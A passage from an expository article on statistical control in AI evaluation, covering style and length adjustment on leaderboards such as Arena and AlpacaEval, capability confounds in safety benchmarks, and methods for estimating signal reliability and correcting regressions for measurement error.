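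Kumaran and colleagues also found that the activations predicted abstention after controlling for both confidence measures, with an AUROC of 0.77. Adding the probabilities of all four options, their entropy and the gap between the top two as controls lowered the AUROC only to 0.75, so the result is unlikely to come from summarising the output distribution too crudely. But all these controls come from that same distribution, so they can't correct for confidence that it doesn't reflect.

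## What happens when evaluation scores are adjusted for length, style or general ability?

Leaderboards for AI models also use statistical control, most often for answer length. Human voters and AI judges both tend to prefer longer answers, so a developer can raise a model's rank by making it write more. Length seems much easier to control for than uncertainty because anyone can count words exactly.

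On Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site calculates ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength β and assumes that

probability that A beats B = logistic(β_A − β_B),

where the logistic function turns any number into a probability. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that ran the site at the time, adds a term for each feature of style:

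probability that A beats B = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

The four features are the numbers of tokens, headings, bold passages and lists. Each z is the difference between the two answers' counts, divided by the sum of those counts and then rescaled. Before rescaling, answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 0.02, and answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33. Every z is zero when two answers have the same counts, so the new strengths estimate how often each model would win with style held constant.

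Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headings and bold text. If the rescaling gives z a standard deviation of 1, an answer one standard deviation longer should win 56 percent of the time against an equally strong model. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, so most of the apparent effect of lists overlapped with length.

The table shows how four models' ranks changed with different controls.

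| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Controlling for formatting moved Claude 3 Opus much further than controlling for length did, even though the formatting coefficients were small. A model's rating changes by the coefficient times the average difference in style between that model and its opponents, so a small coefficient has a large effect on a model with unusual formatting. Claude 3 Opus ranks 14th, 8th or 10th depending on which features are included, and we can't tell from the votes alone which set of features is right.

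LMSYS was following an earlier benchmark, AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, predicted the judge's choices with

log-odds of a win = θ + φ tanh(d/s) + ψh,

where d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and h is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline. The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one. They fit θ, φ and ψ separately for each model, set the length term to zero, and average the predicted chance of winning over all the instructions. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

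### Padding and thoroughness

A token count measures length exactly but is only a proxy for verbosity. Answers can also be long because they are thorough, and adjusting their scores for length may then remove credit for real quality.

Both regressions include a separate strength parameter for each model, so they have to estimate the effect of length from differences between prompts. If a model wins more often on the prompts where its answer is unusually long compared with its opponent's, the coefficient on length is positive. The regressions then use that coefficient to adjust for average differences in length between models.

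Suppose length is the sum of thoroughness and padding, which vary independently and by equal amounts from prompt to prompt. Each unit of thoroughness adds 0.4 to the log-odds of winning because the answer is better. Each unit of length, whether thoroughness or padding, adds another 0.1 because voters like long answers. Half of the variation in length comes from thoroughness, so the coefficient on length is about 0.1 + 0.4/2 = 0.3. The table shows the result for two models that write longer answers than an opponent.

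| How the model differs from its opponent | Fair score | Raw score | Length-controlled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit more thorough | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| One unit more padding | 0 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

The control removes half of the thorough model's real advantage and makes the padded model look worse than an opponent whose answers are just as good. In this example, the raw scores are closer to the fair ones. They are off by the size of the voters' bias, while the controlled scores are off by 0.2 however large that bias is. Adjustment therefore helps only if the bias is above 0.2, and a leaderboard operator can't get the bias from the regression, which estimates only the total of 0.3. LMSYS acknowledge the problem, citing an answer to a reasoning question that is both longer and better because it explains each step.

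The time a model takes to answer is an even more doubtful control. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and loading time. Its users preferred longer answers (a model won 67 percent of comparisons when its answer was 2,000 tokens longer and 20 percent when it was 2,000 tokens shorter) and slower ones. Scale AI suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. But models that reason for longer before answering are also slower, and the reasoning may improve the answer, as it did on difficult prompts in Scale AI's data. When Scale AI controlled for loading time alone, Claude Opus 4.1 fell from second to seventh with extended thinking and from second to fourth without it. The larger fall with extended thinking could partly be due to the control removing a real benefit of thinking.

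Arena's *Sentiment Control* adds emoji counts and a rating of each answer's tone, from "very negative" to "very positive", as controls. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rates the tone, so the rating can be wrong, unlike a word count. The rating can also reflect whether an answer did what the user wanted, because an insulting tone is part of a good answer when a user has asked the chatbot to make fun of them. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65 percent of the time, and Arena attributes this to such requests.

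### Why adjust at all?

Without adjustment, a single sentence in the prompt can greatly change a model's score. Dubois and colleagues told models either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9 percent when concise to 64.3 percent when detailed. After length control, the range was 41.9 to 51.6 percent.

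Even a perfect control might not make the three versions score equally, because a very short answer may leave out something useful. The remaining gap could be a real loss of quality or a length bias that the regression missed. Other models' scores were still easier to raise. Even with length control, an older version of GPT-4 scored 21.6 percent when concise and 33.8 percent when detailed. Similarly, in the 2024 paper *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23 to 29 percent depending only on the length requested.

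Developers tune models for leaderboards. Arena said that the version of Llama 4 Maverick Meta had entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). That version was among the models that dropped when Arena controlled for style, emojis and tone.

Length control also gives developers a new way to cheat. They could cut most of a model's answers to a few characters and leave intact only those that were very good and about as long as the baseline's. The regression would then attribute the losses to short length and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7 percent but the length-controlled one was 25.9 percent. A penalty on large length coefficients reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2 percent. GPT-4 would still have scored higher with its answers intact.

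The other main argument for adjustment is that adjusted scores agree better with human votes. Length control raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models (p = 0.07). But Arena's ratings had no style control at that time, and its voters also liked long answers. The higher correlation suggests that AlpacaEval's AI judge rewarded length in ways that people didn't. It can't show that the adjusted score measures substance alone, because the human ranking used to check it also partly reflects length.

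I think an adjusted score is worth publishing if the unadjusted score appears next to it. Users can then see from a large gap between the two that a model's rank depends on its style, whichever score is fairer.

### What Arena does now

Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* describes the public package that contains the code. Arena's *FAQ* still gives style control as one reason for using the Bradley–Terry model.

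Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that the search ranking went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model by default in August 2025, because style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat. So a coefficient estimated on one kind of conversation may not suit another.

In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from conversations that began with a single model and that the site turned into comparisons partway through. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias. These controls are easier to defend than a control for length, because Arena knows exactly where it placed each answer and which company's model came before, and the quality of an answer can't affect either.

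### Adjusting for size and general ability

Better models score higher on almost everything, so scores on a safety benchmark may rise simply because models have become more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024) combined scores on capability benchmarks into a single capabilities score and compared it with scores on safety benchmarks. About half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. The correlation was high for benchmarks of truthfulness, alignment and some kinds of robustness, relatively low for bias and calibration, and negative for sycophancy and weaponization risk.

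A high correlation between a safety benchmark and general capability is a good reason not to treat a rising score as progress on safety in particular, but it doesn't show that the benchmark measures only capability. If the correlation is 0.9, capability leaves 19 percent of the variance in benchmark scores unexplained. If the benchmark's reliability is also 0.9, 10 of those 19 percentage points are noise and the other 9 are stable differences between models. Those differences could reflect safety, or a kind of capability that the capabilities score missed.

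More recently, *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tried controlling for model size. It tested 54 open-weight models from 23 families on text versions of 13 psychological tasks, such as remembering lists and rating their own confidence. In one of the results that matter for safety, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better in larger models, with AUROC rising by 0.123 for each tenfold increase in size. Ranking models on this measure therefore partly ranks them by size.

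Hou and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the 13 scores that captures the most variance. This first component explained 39 percent of the variance and had a correlation of 0.797 with log parameter count. After they regressed each task's scores on log parameter count and kept the residuals, the first component explained 27 percent.

The 27 percent may not reflect general ability with size removed, because the largest component after the adjustment could be mostly the original second component, or a mixture of the original first and second. The original first component had a variance of 5.1 (39.23 percent of 13 standardized scores), and size accounts for 64 percent of that, which leaves about 1.9. The original second component had a variance of 2.2, which is slightly more.

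Parameter count is also a poor measure of ability. It doesn't reflect the amount or quality of training data, and Hou and colleagues count every parameter even in models that use only some of them at a time. A shared component that remains after controlling for size could be ordinary general ability that size doesn't predict.

Hou and colleagues ran a more demanding test, predicting scores for whole families of models left out of the analysis. They first used the first component of the other 12 tasks, then added a model's scores on tasks of the same type, such as other working-memory tasks. This reduced the error by 3.0 percent, with an interval from −5.9 to 6.0. About 15 percent of random groupings of the tasks reduced it at least as much. An imperfect measure of general ability would tend to create a false gain, so the lack of a clear gain is useful evidence. But when they simulated groups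 of tasks as closely related as they are in people, the interval for the gain excluded zero only 26 times in 100, so the test could easily miss a real effect.

### Which models make the same mistakes?

If two models tend to give the same wrong answers, one is of little use for checking the other. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used models' answers to 100 unrelated, open-ended prompts to try to predict which pairs would give the same wrong answers.

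Researchers measured the distance between each pair of models by how well their answers compress together, since texts with a similar structure take up less space when compressed as one file. They then randomly shuffled the bytes in every answer, which keeps its length and mix of characters but destroys the order, and measured the distances again. They regressed the original distances on the shuffled ones and used the residuals as a measure of how differently two models produce their answers.

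Across ten benchmarks, model pairs that differed more on this measure tended to share fewer wrong answers. The average partial rank correlation was −0.148 (95% interval −0.245 to −0.050), controlling for the pair's average accuracy and the gap between the two models' accuracies. The raw compression distance had a weak relation in the opposite direction, so the result holds only for the residual.

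A linear control for two models' average accuracy and the gap between their accuracies removes only part of the effect of ability on shared mistakes. If models with accuracies a and b made mistakes independently, both would be wrong with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). This depends on the product ab, which equals the square of the average minus the square of half the gap. Tieman and Markou also subtract the agreement expected by chance, which should remove much of the remaining effect. However, they calculate accuracy from the same benchmark answers as the shared mistakes, so the control and the outcome share measurement error.

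When difference in meaning between the answers was also controlled for, the correlation between the compression measure and shared mistakes strengthened to −0.216, which is an example of suppression. Difference in meaning correlates at 0.789 with the compression measure but has almost no relation to shared mistakes (−0.019). Putting these values into the partial correlation formula, along with the compression measure's correlation of −0.148 with shared mistakes, gives −0.22. The same formula gives +0.16 for difference in meaning, controlling for the compression measure, but this describes only the 38 percent of the variance in difference in meaning that the compression measure doesn't predict. Controlling for two better measures of meaning instead gave correlations of −0.128 and −0.106 for the compression measure, so the size of its correlation depends heavily on which measure of meaning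 is used as the control.

Tieman and Markou tested their measure by using it to choose groups of five models that answered by majority vote. These groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for groups of similar ability. An operator can use that result without knowing what the residual measures.

### A few dozen related models

The 38 models form 703 pairs, but each model is in 37 of them, so one unusual model affects many data points. Tieman and Markou therefore resampled models instead of pairs. With this method, and with ability and meaning controlled, the interval excluded zero on only four of the ten benchmarks. Their intervals for the overall averages are less conservative because they were calculated as if the benchmarks were independent. The same 38 models were evaluated on all ten, so a peculiarity of this set of models could affect every benchmark's result.

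Models from the same family are alike, since they often share training data and methods. In a study of 54 independent models with one control signal, a partial correlation must reach about 0.27 to be significant. If models within a family were near-copies, the effective sample size would be closer to the number of families, which is 23 in *CogBattery*, and the correlation would have to reach about 0.42. To account for this similarity, Hou and colleagues resampled whole families, and they found that the second dimension in their data was unstable.

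Small samples make a false effect harder to detect but don't remove it. With 54 independent models, the running example's false partial correlation of 0.22 would be statistically significant in roughly a third of studies, and the estimated correlation in each of those studies would be at least 0.27. Asking each model more questions makes its scores more precise but leaves the sample size at 54 models.

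The results also depend on which models are included. The models in *CogBattery* range from 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters, and a set of similar-sized models would probably show a weaker first component and a smaller drop after controlling for size. A benchmark that seems to measure only capability across such a wide range might still distinguish between the few leading models an operator is choosing from.

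## How can the reliability of a signal be measured and corrected for?

An evaluator who has calculated a threshold reliability still needs to estimate the control signal's actual reliability, usually by measuring the signal more than once on the same answers and seeing how well the measurements agree. Several methods can then use this estimate to correct the regression for noise, but all of them can fail badly if the estimate is wrong.

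A repeat measurement of a token probability has to change something that the evaluator regards as irrelevant, because running the same prompt twice will give almost identical values. What the evaluator chooses to change determines which errors count as noise.

| What changes between repeats | Noise that the repeats reveal | Errors that all the repeats may share |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed for sampling a reply | Luck in a single reply | Quirks of the prompt |
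| Paraphrase of the question | Effects of one wording | Effects of the answer format |
| Order of the answer options | Preference for a position | Effects of the question's wording |
| Judge model | One judge's tastes | Tastes common to all the judges, such as fluency |
| Examples used to train a probe | Accidents of one training set | Faults in how the evaluator labelled the examples |

Some changes in setting alter the quantity being measured, so they shouldn't count as repeats. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, suggest deciding this before the analysis. If the reported result names the setting, as in "two-shot accuracy" (accuracy with two solved examples in the prompt), each setting needs its own analysis. If the result doesn't name the setting and any version could stand in for another, the versions are repeats. On ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B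 by 3.8 percentage points with no examples in the prompt and lost by 16.6 points with two. Averaging the two results puts Qwen ahead by 6.4 points, which is wrong for both settings. A model's confidence before and after it reasons about a question may also be two different quantities.

### Estimating reliability from repeats

Suppose two repeats are Z₁ = T + e₁ and Z₂ = T + e₂, where the noise terms are independent and have the same variance. The repeats have only T in common, so their covariance is var(T) and their correlation is var(T)/var(Z), which is the reliability of a single repeat.

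With more repeats, an evaluator can split them randomly into two halves, average each half, and correlate the averages. This split-half reliability applies to half the data, so it understates the reliability of the full average. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k repeats, where a is the reliability of one:

k a / [1 + (k − 1) a].

To go from half the data to all of it, set k to 2 and a to the split-half correlation.

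In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) used this method on a noisy signal. They put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless pseudo-words before benchmark questions and measured how much a model's accuracy on each question changed. Each model attempted every question 20 times with the pseudo-words and 20 times without. Across eight models, the average split-half reliability of these changes was 0.73 on MMLU-Pro, 0.62 on GPQA, 0.60 on SimpleQA and 0.50 on Humanity's Last Exam. Applying the Spearman–Brown formula to these averages gives about 0.84, 0.77, 0.75 and 0.67, so considerable noise remained even with 40 attempts per question.

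They needed these figures to interpret a null result. On MMLU-Pro, the questions that the pseudo-words affected in one model were unrelated to those affected in another, with an average correlation of 0.00. Noise could hide a real correlation, but every model's full reliability on that benchmark was at least 0.75, so a true correlation of 0.30 would have appeared as at least 0.22.

The intraclass correlation uses all the repeats at once. Let MSW be the average variance among the K repeats of a single answer, and let MSB be K times the variance of the answers' averages. Then

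reliability of one repeat = (MSB − MSW) / [MSB + (K − 1) MSW]

reliability of the average = 1 − MSW/MSB.

In the earlier stated-confidence example, the average confidence had a variance of 80 across answers, and single replies added noise with a variance of 20. With five replies per answer, MSW should be about 20 and MSB about 20 + 5 × 80 = 420. The reliability is then 400/500 = 0.8 for one reply and 400/420 ≈ 0.95 for the average of five, which agrees with the Spearman–Brown formula.

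This version of the intraclass correlation counts a constant difference between judges as noise. If one judge scores every answer two points lower than another, the reliability estimate falls, even though the difference doesn't change how either judge's scores correlate with a probe. A version that gives each judge its own average avoids this, and it is the right one if the same judges rate every answer. If different judges rate different answers, the differences between judges do add noise to the scores.

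### How reliable are model signals?

Question difficulty is a common control, but a single prompt measures it poorly. Li and Ni tested 15 open models with four wordings of the instructions, four orders of the answer options, and either zero or two solved examples. They estimated how reliably one of these 32 prompt configurations measures a question's difficulty for a given model. The reliability never exceeded 0.65 on ARC-Easy or 0.62 on three other benchmarks. In the running example, a control with a reliability of 0.65 would leave a false partial correlation of 0.25. On the three other benchmarks, averaging all 32 configurations gave a reliability of at least 0.91 in all 24 combinations of model and benchmark where a single configuration had a reliability of at least 0.2.

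The reliability of signals from inside a model varies even more. In *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, Basavaraj and Kumar (2026) studied attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between tokens. They measured how closely each head's output aligned with one of its own internal vectors, and how much the model's loss changed when they removed the aligned part. The alignment had a split-half reliability above 0.99 in all three models tested. The change in loss had a reliability of 0.80 in GPT-2 but only 0.42 in Pythia 160M and 0.53 in Pythia 410M, with 64 documents in each half. An evaluator can't assume that a signal is reliable just because another signal from the same network is.

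The source of the noise also depends on the task. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judge models rate 141 responses from a safety benchmark. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance in the estimated average score, and disagreements between judges about particular responses accounted for another 16.7 percent. Prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5 percent. On MMLU, which is scored with an answer key instead of a judge, differences between questions accounted for about 80 percent of the variance and prompt wording for 2.7 percent.

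These are shares of the uncertainty in an average, not reliabilities. The largest share comes from some judges being stricter overall, which wouldn't affect a correlation across responses if every judge rated all of them. Disagreements about particular responses would affect that correlation, and because they partly cancel when Messing averages over 141 responses, the 16.7 percent understates how much they matter for a single rating.

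### When repeats share errors

When repeats share an error, they agree more closely, which makes the signal look more reliable than it is. Suppose a control signal in the running example has a true reliability of 0.7, but a third of its noise comes from a quirk of the prompt that every repeat contains. Two repeats then correlate at 0.8, because they share that noise, and the evaluator counts it as part of the stable value. If the evaluator averages eight repeats, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.97, but the average's squared correlation with the model's uncertainty is only 0.85. This leaves a false partial correlation of 0.13, and even an unlimited number of repeats would leave 0.11.

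Proxy error is an extreme case of this because it is the same in every repeat. Repeats can therefore show that a control is too noisy, but not that it is good enough.

Unsuitable repeats can also make reliability look too low. If a paraphrase changes the meaning of a question, the model's real uncertainty may change too, and the evaluator will mistake that change for noise. As the corrections below show, underestimating reliability can be more harmful than overestimating it.

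Repeats also help separate errors that two signals share. Zhang and colleagues tested whether pseudo-words had larger effects on questions where a model was already uncertain. When they calculated both quantities from the same attempts, the correlation was 0.66 on a log-odds scale. When they used separate attempts, it was 0.21. Some of that drop comes from having fewer attempts for each calculation. They estimate that noise would have reduced even a perfect correlation to about 0.43, which suggests a true correlation of roughly 0.49 (0.21 / 0.43). If the claim concerns the question and not one particular answer, the evaluator in the running example could similarly take the probe score, control signal and outcome from different sampled answers.

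### Averaging repeats

The simplest correction is to measure the control signal several times and use the average in the regression. The table shows the result in the running example when each measurement has a reliability of 0.7 and independent noise.

| Repeats averaged | Reliability of the average | False partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
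| 8 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Averaging seven repeats leaves a false effect of 0.054, and an eighth repeat brings it below 0.05, to 0.048. Averaging needs no estimate of reliability and can't reverse the sign of the effect in this example, but it never removes the false effect completely. With 10,000 independent answers, 0.048 is still almost five standard errors from zero.

The benefit of repeating measurements also depends on what is repeated. In the safety benchmark, Messing projected that moving from one judge and one prompt to three of each would cut the standard error of the average score by 49 percent, at nine times the cost. Increasing to five prompts and eight runs of each combination would cut it by only another 5 percent, at 120 times the original cost. A small pilot study can show whether judges, prompts or random seeds produce most of the noise.

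Using a more flexible model does not remove the need to correct for an unreliable signal. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) added noise to a control variable in simulations and found that a neural network then removed only part of the bias, however large the sample.

### Subtracting the noise

An ordinary regression calculates its slopes from two sets of covariances. If W contains the predictors, here the probe score and control signal, then

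slopes = Cov(W)⁻¹ Cov(W, Y).

Random noise increases the variance of the control signal but, if it is independent of everything else, leaves its covariances unchanged. An errors-in-variables estimator therefore subtracts the noise variance before solving for the slopes:

corrected slopes = (Cov(W) − Cov(error))⁻¹ Cov(W, Y).

In the running example, Cov(error) has 0.3 in the place for the control signal's variance and zeros elsewhere. With one probe and one control, all with a variance of 1, the corrected slope on the probe is

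(a r_XY − r_XZ r_YZ) / (a − r_XZ²),

where a is the reliability that the evaluator assumes for the control. Using the correlations from the running example, this becomes (0.48a − 0.336) / (a − 0.448). The true reliability is 0.7, and the correct answer is zero.

| Assumed reliability | Corrected slope on probe | Corrected partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
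| 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.32 | −0.21 |
| 0.5 | −1.85 | −0.85 |

Correcting with the right reliability removes the false effect exactly, but assuming one that is too low gives the probe a false negative effect. Assuming too low a value also distorts the slope more than assuming too high a value: 0.8 gives a slope of 0.14, while 0.6 gives −0.32. A value below about 0.49 would imply mathematically impossible correlations among the probe, the outcome and real uncertainty, so the correction has no sensible answer.

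Estimating the reliability therefore needs a large sample too. If the evaluator estimates a reliability of 0.7 from two repeats of 100 answers, the 95 percent interval is about 0.58 to 0.79. Over that range, the corrected slope goes from −0.41 to 0.12, before allowing for sampling error in the other correlations. To include all the uncertainty, the evaluator can resample the answers many times and recalculate both the reliability and the slope each time.

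The evaluator doesn't need to correct for noise in the probe to test whether the probe's unique effect is zero. Errors shared between signals do matter, so the evaluator would also have to estimate and subtract their covariances. The correction assumes that noise is unrelated to the true values, but Camuffo and colleagues warn that this is often untrue of labels from language models.

### Modelling the construct

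Structural equation models treat the construct as an unobserved variable and estimate its relations with the other variables in the model. The evaluator specifies which signals measure each construct and which constructs may affect the outcome. Software then finds the parameter values that best reproduce the observed covariances.

In the running example, suppose the evaluator has two measures of output uncertainty, each with a reliability of 0.7. They correlate at 0.70 with each other, 0.67 with the probe and 0.50 with error severity. The first correlation implies that each measure correlates at √0.70 = 0.84 with real uncertainty. Dividing the other two correlations by 0.84 shows that real uncertainty correlates at 0.80 with the probe and 0.60 with error severity. If the probe had no unique effect, it should correlate with error severity at 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48, which is what the evaluator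 observes.

The two measures don't have to be equally reliable. The model has five unknowns and six observed correlations to estimate them from, so one correlation is left over as a check. If one measure shared an error with the probe, for example, the correlations would usually be inconsistent with the model. But if both measures shared the same error, the check would pass and the model would count the error as part of the construct.

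The model also has to let the constructs correlate. A Bayesian model that includes the noise in the control but assumes real uncertainty is unrelated to the probe will still give the false slope of 0.26. Such a model estimates each answer's uncertainty by shrinking the control signal towards its average, and this rescaling doesn't change the slope for the probe.

Westfall and Yarkoni's reanalysis of two personality questionnaires, described earlier, shows that some effects remain under these models. Psychologists think neuroticism in one questionnaire (the NEO) and emotionality in the other (the HEXACO) are somewhat different traits, and each still predicted many kinds of behaviour after controlling for the other. The HEXACO's extra trait, honesty-humility, also predicted some behaviours beyond the five NEO traits, with results much like those from ordinary regression. The results for agreeableness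 were mixed.

Those models estimated reliability from the many questions about each trait. An evaluator with only one measure can instead assume a reliability, fix the noise variance at (1 − reliability) × (observed variance), and repeat the analysis for a range of assumed reliabilities. Westfall and Yarkoni demonstrated this by using people's total scores on each trait to predict how often they used illegal drugs.

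Neuroticism and emotionality each had a significant effect if their reliabilities were at least 0.5, which is plausible. The two versions of agreeableness both had significant effects only if their reliabilities were at least about 0.92, but estimates from the individual questions were only 0.73 and 0.79. The threshold for honesty-humility was 0.78, and the reliabilities averaged 0.74, so the evidence was weak at best. For extraversion, openness and conscientiousness, no assumed reliability gave significant effects for both questionnaires. When the assumed reliability was too low, the models failed to reach a solution or produced impossible correlations.

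This approach suits published probe studies because it needs only the original data and a range of plausible reliabilities. For token probabilities, the range should account for proxy error as well as random noise. The result is then a conditional claim, such as "the probe has a unique effect if output confidence captures at least 80 percent of the variance in uncertainty", and readers can judge whether the condition is plausible.

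The correction makes real effects harder to detect. Westfall and Yarkoni simulated a perfectly measured predictor and a noisy control whose underlying constructs correlated at 0.7. The table gives the approximate number of cases needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real unique effect.

| True partial correlation | Perfect control | Control reliability 0.8 | Control reliability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
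| 0.3 | 80 | 180 | 1,200 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 400 | 2,300 |
| 0.1 | 800 | 1,600 | tens of thousands |

The rate of false findings stayed near 5 percent with the more reliable control and rose to at most about 10 percent with the less reliable one. Token-level studies can often obtain such samples, but studies that compare a few dozen models can't.

### Adding noise to remove it

In simulation extrapolation (SIMEX), the evaluator adds several different amounts of random noise to the control signal, repeats the regression for each amount, and records the slope on the probe. The evaluator then fits a curve to these slopes and extends it back to estimate what the slope would be if the control had no noise at all.

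In the running example, the original noise variance is 0.3 and the slope is 0.26. Adding noise with a variance of 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60 raises the slope to 0.31, 0.34, 0.36 and 0.375. The correct curve through these points gives a slope of zero at zero noise. A quadratic curve, a common choice, gives 0.14 there, so it removes less than half of the false effect even though it fits the simulated slopes closely.

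SIMEX is useful for complicated regressions that have no simple formula for subtracting the noise. It still requires the right noise variance, and the evaluator can't check the shape of the curve at lower noise levels, because nobody can observe the control with less noise than it already has.

Ivey, Field and Xiao (2026), in *What Makes a Good Response?*, used 16,940 responses from research interviews to test which of ten characteristics predicted how much a response contributed to the published findings. A judge model rated seven of the characteristics and the contribution itself. They applied SIMEX to the judge's scores to check whether noise had hidden real effects of clarity and average surprisal (how unexpected the words were). Neither became significant, and relevance to the research question remained by far the strongest predictor.

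However, the coefficient on spontaneity, meaning how much a response added to what the interviewer had asked about, fell from 0.093 to 0.002 after the correction and was no longer significant. Two other characteristics also lost their significance, while the coefficient on relevance rose from 0.922 to 1.320. This pattern would be expected if relevance had been an imperfectly measured control and some of its association with the outcome had been attributed to spontaneity.

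The corrected figures are still uncertain. Ivey and colleagues estimated the noise from rater agreement on only 100 excerpts, which they had chosen to represent all the ratings equally. Reliability depends on how much the true values vary, so the same judge could be less reliable on the whole collection. The judge also rated both the predictors and the outcome, and SIMEX does not remove errors that those ratings share.

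### Using one repeat as an instrument for another

An evaluator who measures the control signal twice can correct for noise without calculating reliability. The evaluator uses one measurement as an instrument for the other, meaning a variable that helps predict the control signal but is unrelated to the noise in the other measurement.

The evaluator first predicts Z₁ from Z₂ and the probe score, then uses those predictions in place of Z₁ in the main regression. In the running example, the best prediction is 0.36X + 0.46Z₂. Regressing the severity of error on the probe and this prediction gives a slope of zero on the probe and 0.72 on the prediction. These are the same answers as the errors-in-variables estimator gives with the right reliability. (Software for instrumental variables also corrects the standard errors, which would be wrong if the evaluator ran the two regressions separately.)

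The repeats don't need to be equally reliable or on the same scale, so one could be a token probability and the other the agreement between several sampled answers. But the noise in Z₂ must be unrelated to the noise in Z₁, and both must be unrelated to errors in the probe or the outcome. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) describes a similar use of repeated experiments, where later outcomes serve as instruments for the first, and notes the same requirement for independent errors.

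*Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) used scores for occupations from two Claude models, Haiku and Sonnet, as instruments for each other. It also estimated reliability as

1 − var(Haiku score − Sonnet score) / [2 × var(Haiku score)].

Any error that the two models share cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other, so it doesn't lower the reliability estimate. Models from the same company may well have similar training data and misconceptions. Using judges from different companies might reduce this problem, but they could still share errors from the text they were all trained on.

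Instruments work poorly when the probe predicts most of what the two repeats have in common. If the probe correlated at 0.95 with real uncertainty instead of 0.8, the weight on Z₂ in the first step would fall from 0.46 to 0.19. Calculating the corrected slope involves dividing by that weight, so when the weight is small, small sampling errors in it can produce large errors in the slope.

### Corrections that return impossible values

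Li and Ni found an extreme example of this problem in the oldest correction, which Charles Spearman proposed in 1904. It divides an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, which should give the correlation without noise. Li and Ni applied it to two scores for how hard a training image is for a classifier to learn. One measures the size of the prediction error early in training, and the other measures how much the probability of the right class fluctuates. They calculated the correlation and the reliabilities from two training seeds, within each of the 100 classes of the image dataset CIFAR-100.

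In 70 of the 100 classes, the corrected correlation was above 1 or below −1, and the largest was about 24,000. Each class had about 500 images, but some of the estimated reliabilities were negative or close to zero, and dividing by a number near zero can produce a result of almost any size. Using separate seeds for the correlation and the reliabilities does not solve this. Li and Ni proved that the correction's average squared error is still infinite under fairly general conditions, although the chance of an extreme result falls quickly as the sample grows.

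Their alternative, gated disattenuation, first tests whether each reliability is significantly above zero. If either fails, the method returns the original correlation and reports that it made no correction. If both pass, it divides the correlation by the square root of the product of their upper confidence bounds, instead of the estimates, and limits the result to between −1 and 1. The method gave a possible value in every CIFAR-100 class, leaving three uncorrected. With all 50,000 images and separate seeds, it raised the correlation between the two scores from 0.64 to 0.88.

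In simulations with 500 cases, where the averaged repeats had a reliability of 0.2, the method reduced the average squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. With 50 cases or fewer, it made no correction in most runs, so it did about as well as not correcting at all. The confidence bounds assume that the noise is normally distributed and equally large for every case.

The reliability used in the correction must be for the same number of repeats as the signal being correlated. Basavaraj and Kumar correlated signals averaged over both halves of their documents, but divided by the reliability of one half. For Pythia 160M, this raised a correlation of 0.149 to 0.231. Using the Spearman–Brown formula first to estimate the reliability of the two-half average would have given about 0.19. They acknowledge the mismatch and present the adjusted figure only as a diagnostic.

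Li and Ni's method is cautious when estimating the size of a single correlation, but its choices would not be cautious when testing whether a probe adds anything to a control signal. In the running example, making no correction would leave the whole false slope of 0.26, and correcting with the upper bound on reliability, 0.79 from 100 answers, would leave 0.12. An evaluator who wants to claim a positive unique effect should instead check that the slope stays positive at the lower bound, which is 0.58 here. The slope at that value is −0.41, so the data don't support the claim. They don't support a negative effect either, since the slope is positive at the upper bound.

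## Which tests and study designs depend less on statistical control?

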